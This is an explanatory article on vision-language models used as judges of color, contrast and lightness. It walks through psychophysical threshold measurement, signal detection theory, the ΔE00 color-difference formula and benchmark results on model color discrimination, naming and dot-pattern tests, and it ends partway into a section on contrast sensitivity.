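# Vision-Language Models as Judges of Color, Contrast and Lightness

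## What a visual judge is and how perceptual thresholds are measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It becomes a VLM judge when someone uses its answer as a measurement, such as a score out of five, a choice between two images or a pass/fail verdict. Researchers who build image generators, photo editors and other image-processing software use VLM judges because panels of human viewers are slow and expensive. Many of their questions concern low-level properties, such as color, contrast and lightness, which can be judged without recognizing objects. Psychophysics, the science that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive, has studied human judgment of these properties since the nineteenth century, and its experiments can be run on models with few changes.

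### One judgment, from file to score

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) asked six VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which of two versions of the same photograph has more contrast. The versions came from ten high-dynamic-range images, which record a wider range of light than a screen can show. Seven tone-mapping operators (algorithms that compress that range to fit a screen) each produced a version of every image, giving 21 possible pairs per image.

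Each version is an 8-bit sRGB file, the usual format for screen images, with three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for every pixel. Mehmood and colleagues sent both files through each model's programming interface without converting them. Software on the model's side then cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the words of the question. The prompt labeled the first image A and the second B, and told the model to pick exactly one for higher contrast, one for higher colorfulness and one for better overall quality, with a short reason each time. The model gave all three verdicts in a single reply, so the contrast answer could influence the later ones. Three repeats of every pair, across all scenes and models, made 3,780 comparisons.

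The researchers converted the A/B choices into scores with Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, a 1927 method that treats an image's apparent contrast as a value that varies from one viewing to the next. If version A beats version B half the time, the two sit at the same point on the scale. If A wins 84% of the time, it sits about one standard unit higher. If A won every comparison, the estimated distance would be infinite, so the method needs some disagreement between trials. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, that disagreement has to come from pooling different scenes.

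The human data came from 20 observers who compared the same images in a dark room, 1.2 meters from a calibrated display of known brightness. The models received the images as numbers, with no information about display brightness or viewing distance.

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three judging formats: a score from 1 to 5, a preference between two candidates, and a ranking of several. Judges of this kind now grade generated images, edited images and the output of research methods. Interface design reviewers face similar questions, such as whether a label stands out from its background.

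The practice could spread to computer vision research, where papers usually compare a new method's output with that of older methods and state which is best on a named criterion. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turned such statements into 309 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 21 VLM judges. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the stated winner on 68.6% of questions, against 32.2% for guessing. Two human raters, working blind on a subset, picked the stated winner on 62.5% and 68.2% of the 88 questions that both felt able to answer, and agreed with each other on 70.5%. This agreement between people sets a low human ceiling, which is the limit on the agreement to expect of any judge.

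### Physical questions and appearance questions

The word "contrast" in the prompt hides a choice between two kinds of question, and the vocabulary of light makes the choice visible.

Luminance is the amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface, with each wavelength weighted by how strongly the eye responds to it. Instruments can measure luminance, whereas brightness and lightness are perceptions. Blakeslee and McCourt (2015), in *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*, give the definitions of the CIE, the international standards body for light and color. Brightness is how much light an area appears to emit. Lightness is the area's brightness relative to that of a similarly lit area that looks white. A sheet of paper carried from sunlight into a dim room loses most of its luminance and much of its brightness, but its lightness hardly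 changes because it still looks white.

Color, too, can be described physically, as a mixture of wavelengths or three numbers in a file, or perceptually, as a hue with a certain lightness and colorfulness. Formulas such as ΔE00 estimate from the numbers how large a color difference will look. Contrast is how much the light and dark parts of an image differ relative to its overall light level. It is simple to calculate for two flat patches, but there are several ways to calculate it for a whole photograph, with no single agreed method.

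A physical question, such as "which patch is lighter in the file?", can be answered from the pixel values, if you account for sRGB values not being proportional to light. A display emits roughly 22% as much light for the value 128 as for 255. An appearance question, such as "which patch looks lighter to a person?", can be answered only by asking people or by using a good model of human perception.

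A question about an image file and one about how people see the image can have different correct answers. Ted Adelson's checker-shadow picture, reproduced on the University of New South Wales teaching page *From pixels to surfaces*, shows a check marked A in the light and a check marked B in a shadow. They have the same luminance, but most people see B as much lighter. A judge that answers "the same" describes the file correctly but not what most people see, and it can't tell from the question "which is lighter?" alone which answer the user wants.

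Human observers have this problem too. Blakeslee and McCourt argue that the everyday definition of lightness, apparent reflectance, covers three different judgments. When a scene contains a visible shadow edge, people can match a patch for its apparent intensity, its apparent ratio to its immediate neighbors, or the shade of gray they infer the surface to be. Their settings differ with the instructions. Blakeslee and McCourt trace much of the disagreement in the lightness literature to experimenters who compared these judgments as if they were the same.

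### The psychometric function

Once the question is clear, the next step is to measure the threshold, or just noticeable difference (JND), which is the smallest difference that an observer detects at a stated rate.

The classic way to find it is the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter fixes a handful of difference sizes in advance, presents each one many times in random order, and records the proportion of responses at each size. In a yes/no task the observer reports whether a difference is there. In a forced-choice task the observer must pick one of the options, for instance which of two images has the higher contrast, and "I can't tell" is not allowed. Plotted against the size of the difference, the proportions trace an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write it in its usual general form:

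P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

P(x) is the probability of a correct answer (or of a "yes") at a physical difference of size x. F(x) represents the perceptual mechanism and climbs from 0 to 1 as the difference grows. The other two symbols account for everything unrelated to perception. The guess rate γ is the floor of the curve, the probability of a correct answer (or of a "yes") when there is no difference to see. It is 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four; in a yes/no task it depends on the observer. The lapse rate λ lowers the ceiling of the curve. It is the rate of errors that happen however obvious the difference is, for example because the observer blinked or pressed the wrong key. A VLM judge can lapse by refusing to answer or by giving a reply that the scoring software cannot read. Vu and colleagues count unreadable replies as wrong answers.

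In an invented experiment, an observer compares two copies of a photograph, one with its tones stretched to raise the contrast, and must choose the one with more contrast. There are 100 trials at each level of stretching.

| Contrast added to one copy | Correct out of 100 | F(x), with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 61 | 0.23 |
| 4% | 70 | 0.42 |
| 6% | 80 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 91 | 0.85 |
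| 16% | 98 | 1.00 |

The usual threshold for a choice between two options is 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The observer scores 70% at a difference of 4% and 80% at a difference of 6%, so a straight line between them puts the threshold at 5%. With 100 trials per level, each score has a standard error of about four or five percentage points, which moves the threshold by up to one percentage point of contrast either way. The last column comes from solving the formula for F(x) and shows that 55 correct answers out of 100 mean almost no perception.

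The 75% convention applies only to a forced choice between two options. Kalloniatis and Luu, in *Psychophysics of Vision*, set the threshold at 50% for a yes/no task, where the curve can run from 0% to 100%, and at 62.5% for a choice among four options, where it starts at 25%. A threshold is therefore almost useless without the task and the percentage. It also depends on the pattern, because people need more contrast to see very fine detail than medium detail, as the contrast sensitivity function describes.

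A single lapse can greatly distort a fitted curve. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who has answered all 49 trials correctly at the strongest level of a two-option task, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. If the experimenter fixes the lapse rate λ at zero, this one miss cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560, because a curve that has to end at 100% can only accommodate the miss by rising more slowly. When Wichmann and Hill let λ vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope was 1.062, close to the original. They write that an observer with a true lapse rate above 0.06 needs more encouragement or possibly replacing. Letting λ vary in this way also suits a VLM judge that occasionally returns nonsense on an easy pair.

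### Sensitivity and response bias

Many automated image checks use a yes/no question such as "Is there any visible difference between these two images?" The answer depends on both what the observer perceives and how much evidence the observer needs before saying "yes".

Signal detection theory separates the two by adding trials on which the correct answer is "no". A hit is a "yes" when there is a difference, and a false alarm is a "yes" when there is none. The sensitivity index d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1). Imagine two observers who each look at 200 pairs with a 5% contrast difference and 200 identical pairs:

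| Observer | "Yes" on different pairs | "Yes" on identical pairs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 34 (17%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1.0 |
| Liberal | 154 (77%) | 80 (40%) | 1.0 |

The value of d′ is −0.95 − (−1.96) for the cautious observer and 0.74 − (−0.25) for the liberal one. Both come to 1.0, so the two perceive the difference equally well. An observer's yes/no threshold can be defined as the contrast difference at which they say "yes" half the time. If d′ grows in proportion to the contrast difference, this threshold is about 1.3% for the liberal observer and about 9.8% for the cautious one. Response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the image shows, accounts for all of this more than sevenfold gap. In a two-option forced choice, both would score about 76% at the 5% difference.

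The false-alarm rates in this example come from *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which draws three quite different yes/no curves from the same sensitivity. Yes/no tasks are still useful because, for the same number of trials, their thresholds vary only 25–50% as much as forced-choice ones. Guessing alone gets half the answers right in a two-option forced-choice task, so only the upper half of the curve's range is left to measure sensitivity. The paper's procedure estimates the false-alarm rate along with the sensitivity, and it gave a usable threshold in about 25 trials.

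Real observers show the effect as well. In *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026) had 69 people look for faint gray circles in a checkerboard. They used a staircase, a procedure that makes the target fainter after correct answers and stronger after misses. The classic version, which counts only hits, gave an average threshold of 44 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. A version that also counted correct answers on empty checkerboards gave 33. When the researchers then tested people at these levels, accuracy was 84% at the classic threshold and 71% at the other, against a target of 70%. Part of the gap arises because the classic staircase is designed to find the level that gives 70% hits, and an observer with 70% hits and 10% false alarms is 80% accurate. In practice, a "70% threshold" can be misread because it can mean either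 70% hits or 70% accuracy. Accuracy doesn't remove bias completely either. A person with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of 1.05, and one with 50% and 10% has a d′ of 1.28, though both are right 70% of the time.

The simple d′ formula assumes that perception is equally noisy with and without a target, but detection data often suggest more variability when the target is present (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026, *Don't use d′ for visual detection*).

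Forced choice avoids the yes/no criterion, because the observer only compares two impressions and reports the stronger one, but the observer may still prefer one position. In tests by Vu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the last option on 36.3% of questions, where uniform guessing would give 30.0%. The small open model Gemma-4-E4B had no such preference, but it picked the same image under every ordering of the options on only 20.4% of questions. That looks more like guessing, which reflects low sensitivity. Swapping the order of the images on half the trials keeps a position preference from favoring either image, but it doesn't help a judge that can't tell them apart.

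### When the criterion means something else

A judge can thus be wrong because its sensitivity is too low or because its answers are biased. It can also misinterpret the criterion, which is the hardest error to notice. For example, a judge might pick the more colorful image whenever the question is about contrast. It could still detect tiny differences, have no preference for A or B, and repeat its verdicts consistently. If the higher-contrast images in the test set also happen to be more colorful, its score will look excellent.

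A judge's answers can be repeatable without matching those of human observers. In the tone-mapping comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its contrast answer across the three repeats on only 1.9% of pairs, but its contrast ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with the human observers' ranking. Qwen3-VL was about as repeatable, at 2.5%, and its correlation was 0.86. With only seven operators to rank, a correlation of 0.54 could easily be chance.

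A judge can perceive an image correctly and still give a wrong verdict. Park and colleagues gave VLM judges pairs of written answers about an image, one correct and one altered to misdescribe something visible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of cases. In somewhat more than half of these failures, it had answered correctly when asked directly about the visual detail, so it had the information but did not use it in its verdict. These judges were small and graded text, and a judge that compares images directly may behave differently.

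Vu and colleagues tested whether six judges relied on the criterion they were given by replacing the specific question with "Which output is better overall?" Accuracy fell by only 1.6 to 8.7 percentage points, so the judges kept 86–97% of their original accuracy without being told the criterion. The models may largely ignore the criterion, but the winning image may also well be the best both on the named criterion and overall, because in this benchmark it always comes from the source paper's own method or a variant of it. Distinguishing these explanations requires pairs in which one image is better on the criterion and the other is better overall, such as a dull image with high contrast beside a vivid one with low contrast.

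## Small color differences

One of the simplest questions to ask a VLM judge is whether two flat patches have the same color. Human data on this question are unusually plentiful because makers of paint, textiles and displays have long needed to know how much a color can change before a customer notices. Their work led to the ΔE00 formula. A VLM receives exact pixel values, so in principle it could detect a change of one step in one channel, which no person would notice.

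### MacAdam's ellipses

In 1942 the physicist David MacAdam published the measurements that most later work builds on. His observer repeatedly adjusted one light until it matched another. The settings scattered around the true match, and the width of the scatter showed how large a difference the observer could miss. MacAdam held luminance fixed and varied only chromaticity, the part of a color that doesn't depend on the amount of light. The scatter around each of 25 reference colors formed an ellipse on the CIE's chromaticity diagram, a flat map of visible colors.

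The ellipses are elongated, point in different directions, and are much larger in the green region than in the blue. If equal distances on that map looked like equal color differences, the ellipses would all be circles of the same size.

Signal detection theory explains why the shape is an ellipse. For a small shift (Δx, Δy) away from a reference color, sensitivity follows

d′² = E(Δx)² + 2F ΔxΔy + G(Δy)²

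E, F and G describe how well the observer discriminates in each direction from that color. All the shifts that give the same d′ lie on one ellipse, and F tilts it. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (Menke, 2026) derives these coefficients from a model of color-sensitive nerve cells in the visual cortex and fits 17 parameters to four sets of human thresholds, including MacAdam's. The misfit ranges from about 21 to 31, where 0 is a perfect fit, so the model leaves a good deal unexplained.

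MacAdam's ellipses came from one observer at one luminance. Extending them is slow because, with standard methods, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of color dimensions. *Efficient Characterization of Human Color Discrimination Thresholds Using Adaptive Sampling* describes a faster method in which software chooses each new trial and a statistical model estimates thresholds for colors between those tested. The proof of concept used five participants and covered a single plane of color space.

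### From file values to CIELAB

The straight-line distance between two colors' RGB values is a poor predictor of how different they look. Green supplies about 72% of the luminance of an sRGB white, red 21% and blue 7%, so equal steps in different channels can change luminance by different amounts. The stored values are also not proportional to light. Vision responds more to ratios of light than to absolute amounts. Under Weber's law, the smallest detectable increase in a light is roughly a constant fraction of its current intensity.

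The CIE introduced CIELAB in 1976 to even out these steps. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* axis runs from green to red and the b* axis from blue to yellow, with grays at zero on both. A color's distance from gray is its chroma, and its direction from gray is its hue.

Here is the calculation for two neighboring grays, 128 and 130 in every channel:

| Step | Gray 128 | Gray 130 |
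|---|---|---|
| Divide by 255 to get v | 0.502 | 0.510 |
| Undo the sRGB curve: Y = ((v + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 | 0.2159 | 0.2232 |
| L* = 116 × Y^(1/3) − 16 | 53.59 | 54.37 |

Y is the luminance as a fraction of white. For a gray, it equals the value from the second step because all three channels are the same. The two grays differ by 0.78 in L*, and since both have zero chroma, 0.78 is also the Euclidean CIELAB distance between them.

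### What ΔE00 corrects

CIELAB turned out to be uneven too, especially for vivid colors and blues. CIEDE2000, the formula behind ΔE00, keeps its coordinates and reweights the differences:

ΔE00 = √[(ΔL′/K_L S_L)² + (ΔC′/K_C S_C)² + (ΔH′/K_H S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/K_C S_C)(ΔH′/K_H S_H)]

ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, calculated after stretching the a* axis by up to 50% for colors near gray. The K factors adjust for viewing conditions and normally equal 1.

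S_L equals 1 at L* 50 and rises to about 1.75 at black and at white, so a given step in L* counts for less at the ends of the scale. S_C is 1 plus 0.045 times the average chroma. At a chroma of 60 it reaches 3.7, which cuts a chroma difference to about a quarter of its value near gray. S_H also grows with chroma, but more slowly, and includes a factor that depends on hue. R_T is close to zero for most colors but matters in the blue region, where the human ellipses are tilted, so chroma and hue differences can't be added as if they were independent.

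For the two grays, S_L is 1.04 and ΔE00 comes to 0.75. A common rule of thumb puts the threshold for careful side-by-side viewing at about 1, so most people would struggle to tell these patches apart. The same calculation for larger steps shows how far file distance and appearance can diverge:

| First color (R, G, B) | Second color | sRGB distance | ΔE00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, 128, 128 | 130, 130, 130 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
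| 128, 128, 128 | 138, 138, 138 | 17.3 | 3.7 |
| 128, 128, 128 | 128, 138, 128 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 128, 128, 128 | 128, 128, 138 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0, 200, 0 | 0, 200, 10 | 10 | 0.3 |

Adding ten steps of green to a gray gives more than twice the ΔE00 of adding ten steps to all three channels, because the green tints a neutral color. Ten steps of blue are obvious on the gray but invisible on the vivid green, partly because raising an sRGB channel from 0 to 10 adds less than a tenth as much light as raising it from 128 to 138. The other reason is that ΔE00 gives much less weight to differences between high-chroma colors.

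### Where ΔE00 stops being reliable

The CIE specifies reference conditions for the formula: uniform patches that touch along an edge, fill more than 4 degrees of the visual field (a coin at arm's length covers about 2), sit on a mid-gray background in good light, and differ by no more than 5 CIELAB units. Photographs meet few of these conditions. People are worse at seeing color differences in small areas, particularly along the blue-yellow axis. Texture also hides differences in lightness, so the textile industry commonly sets K_L to 2, which halves the weight of lightness.

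A large color difference looks smaller than the sum of the small steps that make it up. *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (Stark, Turton and Bujack) studies this effect along two color paths, from green to pink and from blue to orange. Earlier work had found it along the luminance axis. A ΔE00 of 40 therefore doesn't mean that two colors look twice as different as a pair with a ΔE00 of 20, and a judge that ranks badly mismatched colors by how different they look may have good reason to disagree with the formula.

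The data behind the formula also have gaps. Korchagin, Lobarev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics* that published color-difference data cover about 40% of the chromaticity diagram, while the widest-gamut displays on sale cover two thirds of it. Printed samples couldn't reproduce the saturated colors outside the covered area. The vivid green in the last row of the table is closer to these poorly tested colors than the grays are, so its 0.3 is less reliable.

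Color standards describe an average observer, built from a few dozen people, but individuals differ from it in their eye pigments and cone sensitivity. Korchagin and colleagues simulated 151 people with normal color vision looking at a calibrated wide-gamut monitor. The color they saw differed from the intended one by 1.2 to 2.5 ΔE00 on average, depending on the color. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, whites that people had matched by eye on an LCD and a laser projector differed by up to 18.5 ΔE00. Such shifts tend to move both patches of a pair in a similar way, so they matter more for judging whether a color is true to its reference than for judging whether two colors differ. Because of this variation between people, no single threshold is right for every viewer.

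### Whether models share the human color space

*Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* (2026) is the most direct test of a VLM's color discrimination. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in more than 68,000 trials across three tasks: finding the odd one out, deciding whether two colors are the same or different, and triplet matching, which usually means choosing which of two colors is closer to a third. Some experiments varied only chromaticity, and others varied all three dimensions of CIELAB. The researchers then compared several distance measures to see which best explained where the models began to detect a difference.

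ΔE00 outperformed straight-line distance in sRGB, linear RGB (sRGB with its transfer curve undone) and CIE XYZ (the light measurements from which CIELAB is calculated) in both models and all three tasks. The agreement across tasks is important because response bias can affect answers to a same/different question, while the odd-one-out task largely avoids it.

For colors that differed only in chromaticity, ΔE00 was a sufficient statistic, meaning that knowing where the colors lie or in which direction they differ doesn't improve the prediction of the model's answer. When lightness varied as well, the answers deviated systematically from this pattern, depending on the axis of the difference. A lightness difference and a hue difference with the same ΔE00 may therefore not be equally visible to a model. The formula fits worst on lightness, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to judge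 contrast or lightness. These deviations may not be unique to models, though. The formula has an adjustable lightness parameter, K_L, because the weight of lightness in human judgments changes with the viewing conditions.

This result concerns the shape of the model's color space, meaning which differences the model finds harder to see than others. It doesn't establish how large a difference must be before the model notices it. Suppose a person needs a ΔE00 of 1 to notice a difference anywhere in color space, and a model needs 6. ΔE00 would fit both perfectly, but the model would miss every difference between 1 and 6. A second model with a threshold of 0.2 would fit just as well, and it would report differences that nobody sees. To know whether a model's "no visible difference" matches a person's, you need its threshold in ΔE00 units, measured with the same prompt and image size that the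 judge will use.

ΔE00 was compared with three measures of distance in the model's input or in physical light, and any reasonable perceptual formula might have outperformed them. Its advantage over sRGB distance therefore doesn't show that the models follow the finer corrections in ΔE00, such as the one for blue, more closely than they follow plain CIELAB.

The same study tested which color distance best matches the internal representations of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct at each layer, to find where the perceptual structure arises. At the patch embeddings, the first step that turns pixels into vectors, sRGB distance accounted for 97% of the variation (R² = 0.97) and ΔE00 for 46%. This is expected, because that step usually just multiplies pixel values by fixed weights, so colors with similar pixel values get similar vectors. The human-like spacing emerges in later layers.

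The paper's explanation is that the models inherited human color space from the people who produced their training data. This is plausible because people choose the colors in designed images, adjust photographs until they look right, and write captions with color words. But the probes locate the structure without showing its cause. One way to test this would be to train otherwise identical models on images with altered colors. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compares image encoders, the components that turn pixels into vectors, with ΔE00 regions around 18 reference colors.

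Other evidence suggests that some models have weak spots that a single formula would not predict. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o on hue shifts in two greens, a blue, a red and a magenta. The model did worst on magenta, where its performance fell toward 0%. Its performance on brightness changes did not differ notably between the colors. *VLM's Eye Examination* (2024) found that two older models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, distinguished greens less well than reds and blues.

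If ΔE00 alone determined how visible a color shift is, equal shifts would be about equally visible in magenta and in blue. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because *VLM-SubtleBench* measured its shifts in OKLAB, a newer color space that spaces colors differently, and GPT-4o is at least a generation older than Gemini 3 Flash. But the older models were weak on different colors, so a judge that passes a test on reds might still fail on greens or magentas.

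### Naming colors

A judge usually explains its verdict in words, and people often check color by name ("the jacket should be teal"). Naming is coarser than discrimination because one name covers many colors that are easy to tell apart.

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) repeated Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's classic color-naming experiment with six open VLMs of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The VLMs had to name each of 330 color chips in a single word. They matched people on 83% to 100% of the 111 chips for which human naming data exist, which are mostly saturated and typical examples of their category. Over all 330 chips, they agreed with two computational models of human naming on 64% to 83%.

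These figures understate the drop, because the 330 chips include the 111 easy ones. GLM-4.1V scored 100% on the easy chips and about 77% on the full set. If the easy chips also count as correct in the full set, it got only about two thirds of the other 219 right. However, the reference answers for those chips come from a formula rather than a panel of people, and people agree less on in-between colors, so some of the shortfall is due to the reference.

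In a second experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues dropped the one-word rule and had the models name 957 uniform color samples freely, 100 times each. Twenty-one terms appeared in every model's answers and made up about 68% of all responses. More than 88% of the answers from GLM-4.1V and MiniCPM-V 4.5 used these shared terms, so they called a wide range of blues just "blue". Qwen2.5 used other terms about half the time, mostly basic names with a modifier, such as "light blue".

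Qwen2.5 had a richer color vocabulary than GLM-4.1V but used it less consistently. When a sample had to get the same name in all 100 answers, GLM-4.1V had 24 color names with at least one such sample, and Qwen2.5 had 2. Neither habit suits a judge very well, because GLM-4.1V gives different colors the same name, while Qwen2.5 varies its wording in ways that may not reflect any difference in the image.

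Names also depend on things other than the color. When the researchers rendered the 957 colors on 3D objects, the same color received different names on different objects. Within one model family, changing the size of the language model while keeping the image encoder fixed also shifted the vocabulary. The language of the prompt mattered as well. All models shared 22 color terms in Chinese and 21 in English, but 13 in Spanish and only 6 or 7 in French, Italian and Portuguese. So a model may distinguish two patches that it gives the same name, and a changed name doesn't prove that it detected a change in color. A direct comparison of the two images is a better test of whether the jacket in the edited photograph has kept its color.

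### ColorBench

Broader benchmarks mix color discrimination with counting, recognition and reasoning. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested 32 VLMs on more than 1,400 items in 11 tasks and added OpenAI's o3, in its April 2025 version, for the ten tasks on perception and reasoning. Three people supplied the human baseline by answering 50 questions per task. Some of the tasks bear directly on judging:

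| Task (accuracy, %) | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object's color, or say which color is absent | 92.0 | 76.3 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| Compare colors ("which object is darker?") | 79.8 | 66.3 | 70.3 | 82.2 |
| Estimate the share of the image that a color fills | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 | 71.6 |
| Count the different colors | 62.0 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 46.1 |
| Pick the color code of a flat patch | not tested | 40.6 | 52.1 | 57.2 |
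| Read a figure in a dot pattern | 94.0 | 58.6 | 49.6 | 63.1 |

The comparison task is the closest to what a judge does, and o3 matched people on it. The gap was about two points, which is not meaningful with 101 questions and three human participants. o3 beat people by 12 points at estimating the share of an image that a color fills. Liang and colleagues suggest that it may have used analysis tools, in which case it would have measured the pixels while the human participants estimated by eye.

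Each image in the color-code task is one flat color, and the answer options are codes such as RGB values. The correct answer depends only on the pixel values, so a one-line script would get every item right, but even o3 scored only 57%. A model can thus compare colors about as well as people do without reliable access to the numbers in the file.

One part of the benchmark tests whether irrelevant color changes affect a model's answers. The researchers took 493 images with questions unrelated to color and made nine recolored versions of each by shifting hues in the whole image or in one region. A model passed an image only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine recolored versions. GPT-4o passed 46% of the images, Gemini 2.0 Flash 71% and the open model InternVL2.5-78B 86%. GPT-4o's score rose to 70% when the prompt told it to reason step by step first. A model also fails an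 image if it gets the original wrong, so the score reflects general ability as well as stability under color changes. Still, a judge comparing two edits with different color casts could easily let the cast affect its verdict on sharpness or composition.

All these scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are more useful as a list of things to check than as a description of current judges. The GPT-4o column needs extra caution because the benchmark's builders used GPT-4o's predictions, along with human review, to filter out poor items.

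### Dot-pattern tests

The last task in the table is based on the Ishihara test for color blindness. Each plate is a field of dots of various sizes and shades, some of which form a number in a different color. People with normal color vision can read the number at a glance. Several teams have tested VLMs on such plates, and the results look very poor, but they are weaker evidence about color vision than the test's name suggests.

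*ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models from 2024 could read numbers from 0 to 99 on 500 plates. Each plate had a control version without the background dots. GPT-4o read 31% of the full plates and 96% of the controls. Seven of the nine models read fewer than 10% of the full plates. Twenty people, shown a sample of ten full plates and ten controls, read 89% of the plates and 97% of the controls.

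The researchers also asked yes/no questions about whether a particular number was in the image, sometimes naming the right number and sometimes a wrong one. This gives hits and false alarms, and so d′:

| Model | "Yes" to the right number | "Yes" to a wrong number | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.6% | 44.6% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.0% | 22.0% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 96.6% | 92.4% | 0.4 |
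| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 67.2% | 0.0 |

Qwen2-VL-72B has the highest hit rate of the four but can barely tell the right number from a wrong one, because it nearly always says yes. Claude 3 Haiku said yes to fewer than 1% of questions, whether the number offered was right or wrong. Ling and colleagues treat balanced scores on the two kinds of question as the sign of ability, which would put GPT-4o mini ahead of GPT-4o. Measured by d′, the two models are close, with GPT-4o slightly better and more inclined to say yes.

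In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the test with 25 pairs of colors, which they chose using ΔE00 and then checked by eye. In May 2025 the best of nine models, GPT-4.1, read 33.6% of two-digit plates, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 0.4%. Sixteen volunteers averaged 99.4%. ResNet-50, an older and much smaller image classifier, reached 96.5% after training on 2,000 examples, so the images contained enough information to read the numbers. Both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the same numbers perfectly as plain white text on black.

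The models seem to have mostly lacked the ability to group scattered dots by color while ignoring random variation in size and lightness. This explanation fits the details better than poor color discrimination does. On 100 of the plates, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 34% to 49% when the researchers shrank the image from 900 pixels to 300. Shrinking adds no color information, but it blurs the dots together, as squinting does, and makes the shape of the digits stand out. In *ColorBench*, turning the dot patterns gray hurt about half of the models and helped the other half, which would be strange if the models had been reading the figures by hue. The control plates of Ling and colleagues also support this explanation, since most models could join colored dots into a digit once the competing dots were gone.

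Reading dot patterns requires grouping as well as telling colors apart, so a low score is weak evidence that a judge can't see a color difference between two flat patches. A high score wouldn't show that the judge can detect small enough differences. Dot-pattern scores are better evidence about other tasks that need grouping, such as spotting a faint color cast spread over a noisy texture.

*Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs can answer Ishihara plates, which screen for red-green color deficiency, as a person with that deficiency would. The models defaulted to the answers of someone with normal color vision. This matters when an interface reviewer asks a VLM judge whether a red label stands out on green for users with red-green deficiency, which affects roughly one in twelve men of northern European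 descent. The reviewer can instead convert the image with a simulation of deficient color vision and ask about the converted image, so the model doesn't have to infer what those users see.

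## Contrast and visible distortion

Color-difference formulas compare two flat patches, but most checks on a processed photograph concern patterns, such as whether the tones have become flatter, whether compression has left visible marks, or whether a faint texture has survived. Contrast measures how strong a pattern is, and vision scientists know a great deal about how much contrast people need to see one.

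### Three formulas for contrast

Three formulas are in common use, all based on luminance (L):

| Name | Formula | Usual subject |
|---|---|---|
| Weber contrast | (L − L_background) / L_background | A small object on a large, even background |
| Michelson contrast | (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min) | Stripes and other repeating patterns |
| RMS (root-mean-square) contrast | Standard deviation of L / mean of L | Noise and photographs |

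A mid-gray label (128 in every channel) that covers a tenth of a white page has about 22% of the white's luminance, so its Weber contrast is −0.78 and its Michelson contrast is 0.64. The page's RMS contrast is only 0.26, because most of the page is uniform. If the label covered half of the page, the RMS contrast would rise to 0.64 and the other two would stay the same. Image-processing software often computes RMS contrast from stored pixel values instead of luminance, which gives 0.16 for the original page. Web accessibility rules use another formula, a ratio of the two luminances. The word "contrast" in a prompt could refer to any of these measures.

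Weber contrast is named after Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable change in a light is a fixed fraction of its intensity, about 1–2% in ordinary conditions. Similarly, in patterns that are already easy to see, the smallest change in contrast that people notice is very roughly 10–20% of the existing contrast. The same absolute increase in contrast can therefore be obvious in a hazy photograph and go unnoticed in a high-contrast one.

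### The human contrast sensitivity function

The contrast people need to see a pattern also depends on how fine the pattern is. Vision scientists usually measure this with gratings, which are stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark and back. They describe fineness by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. At each frequency they find the threshold contrast, the lowest contrast at which the observer can detect the grating. Sensitivity is the inverse of this threshold, so an observer who needs a contrast of 0.5% has a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) gives the sensitivity at each frequency.

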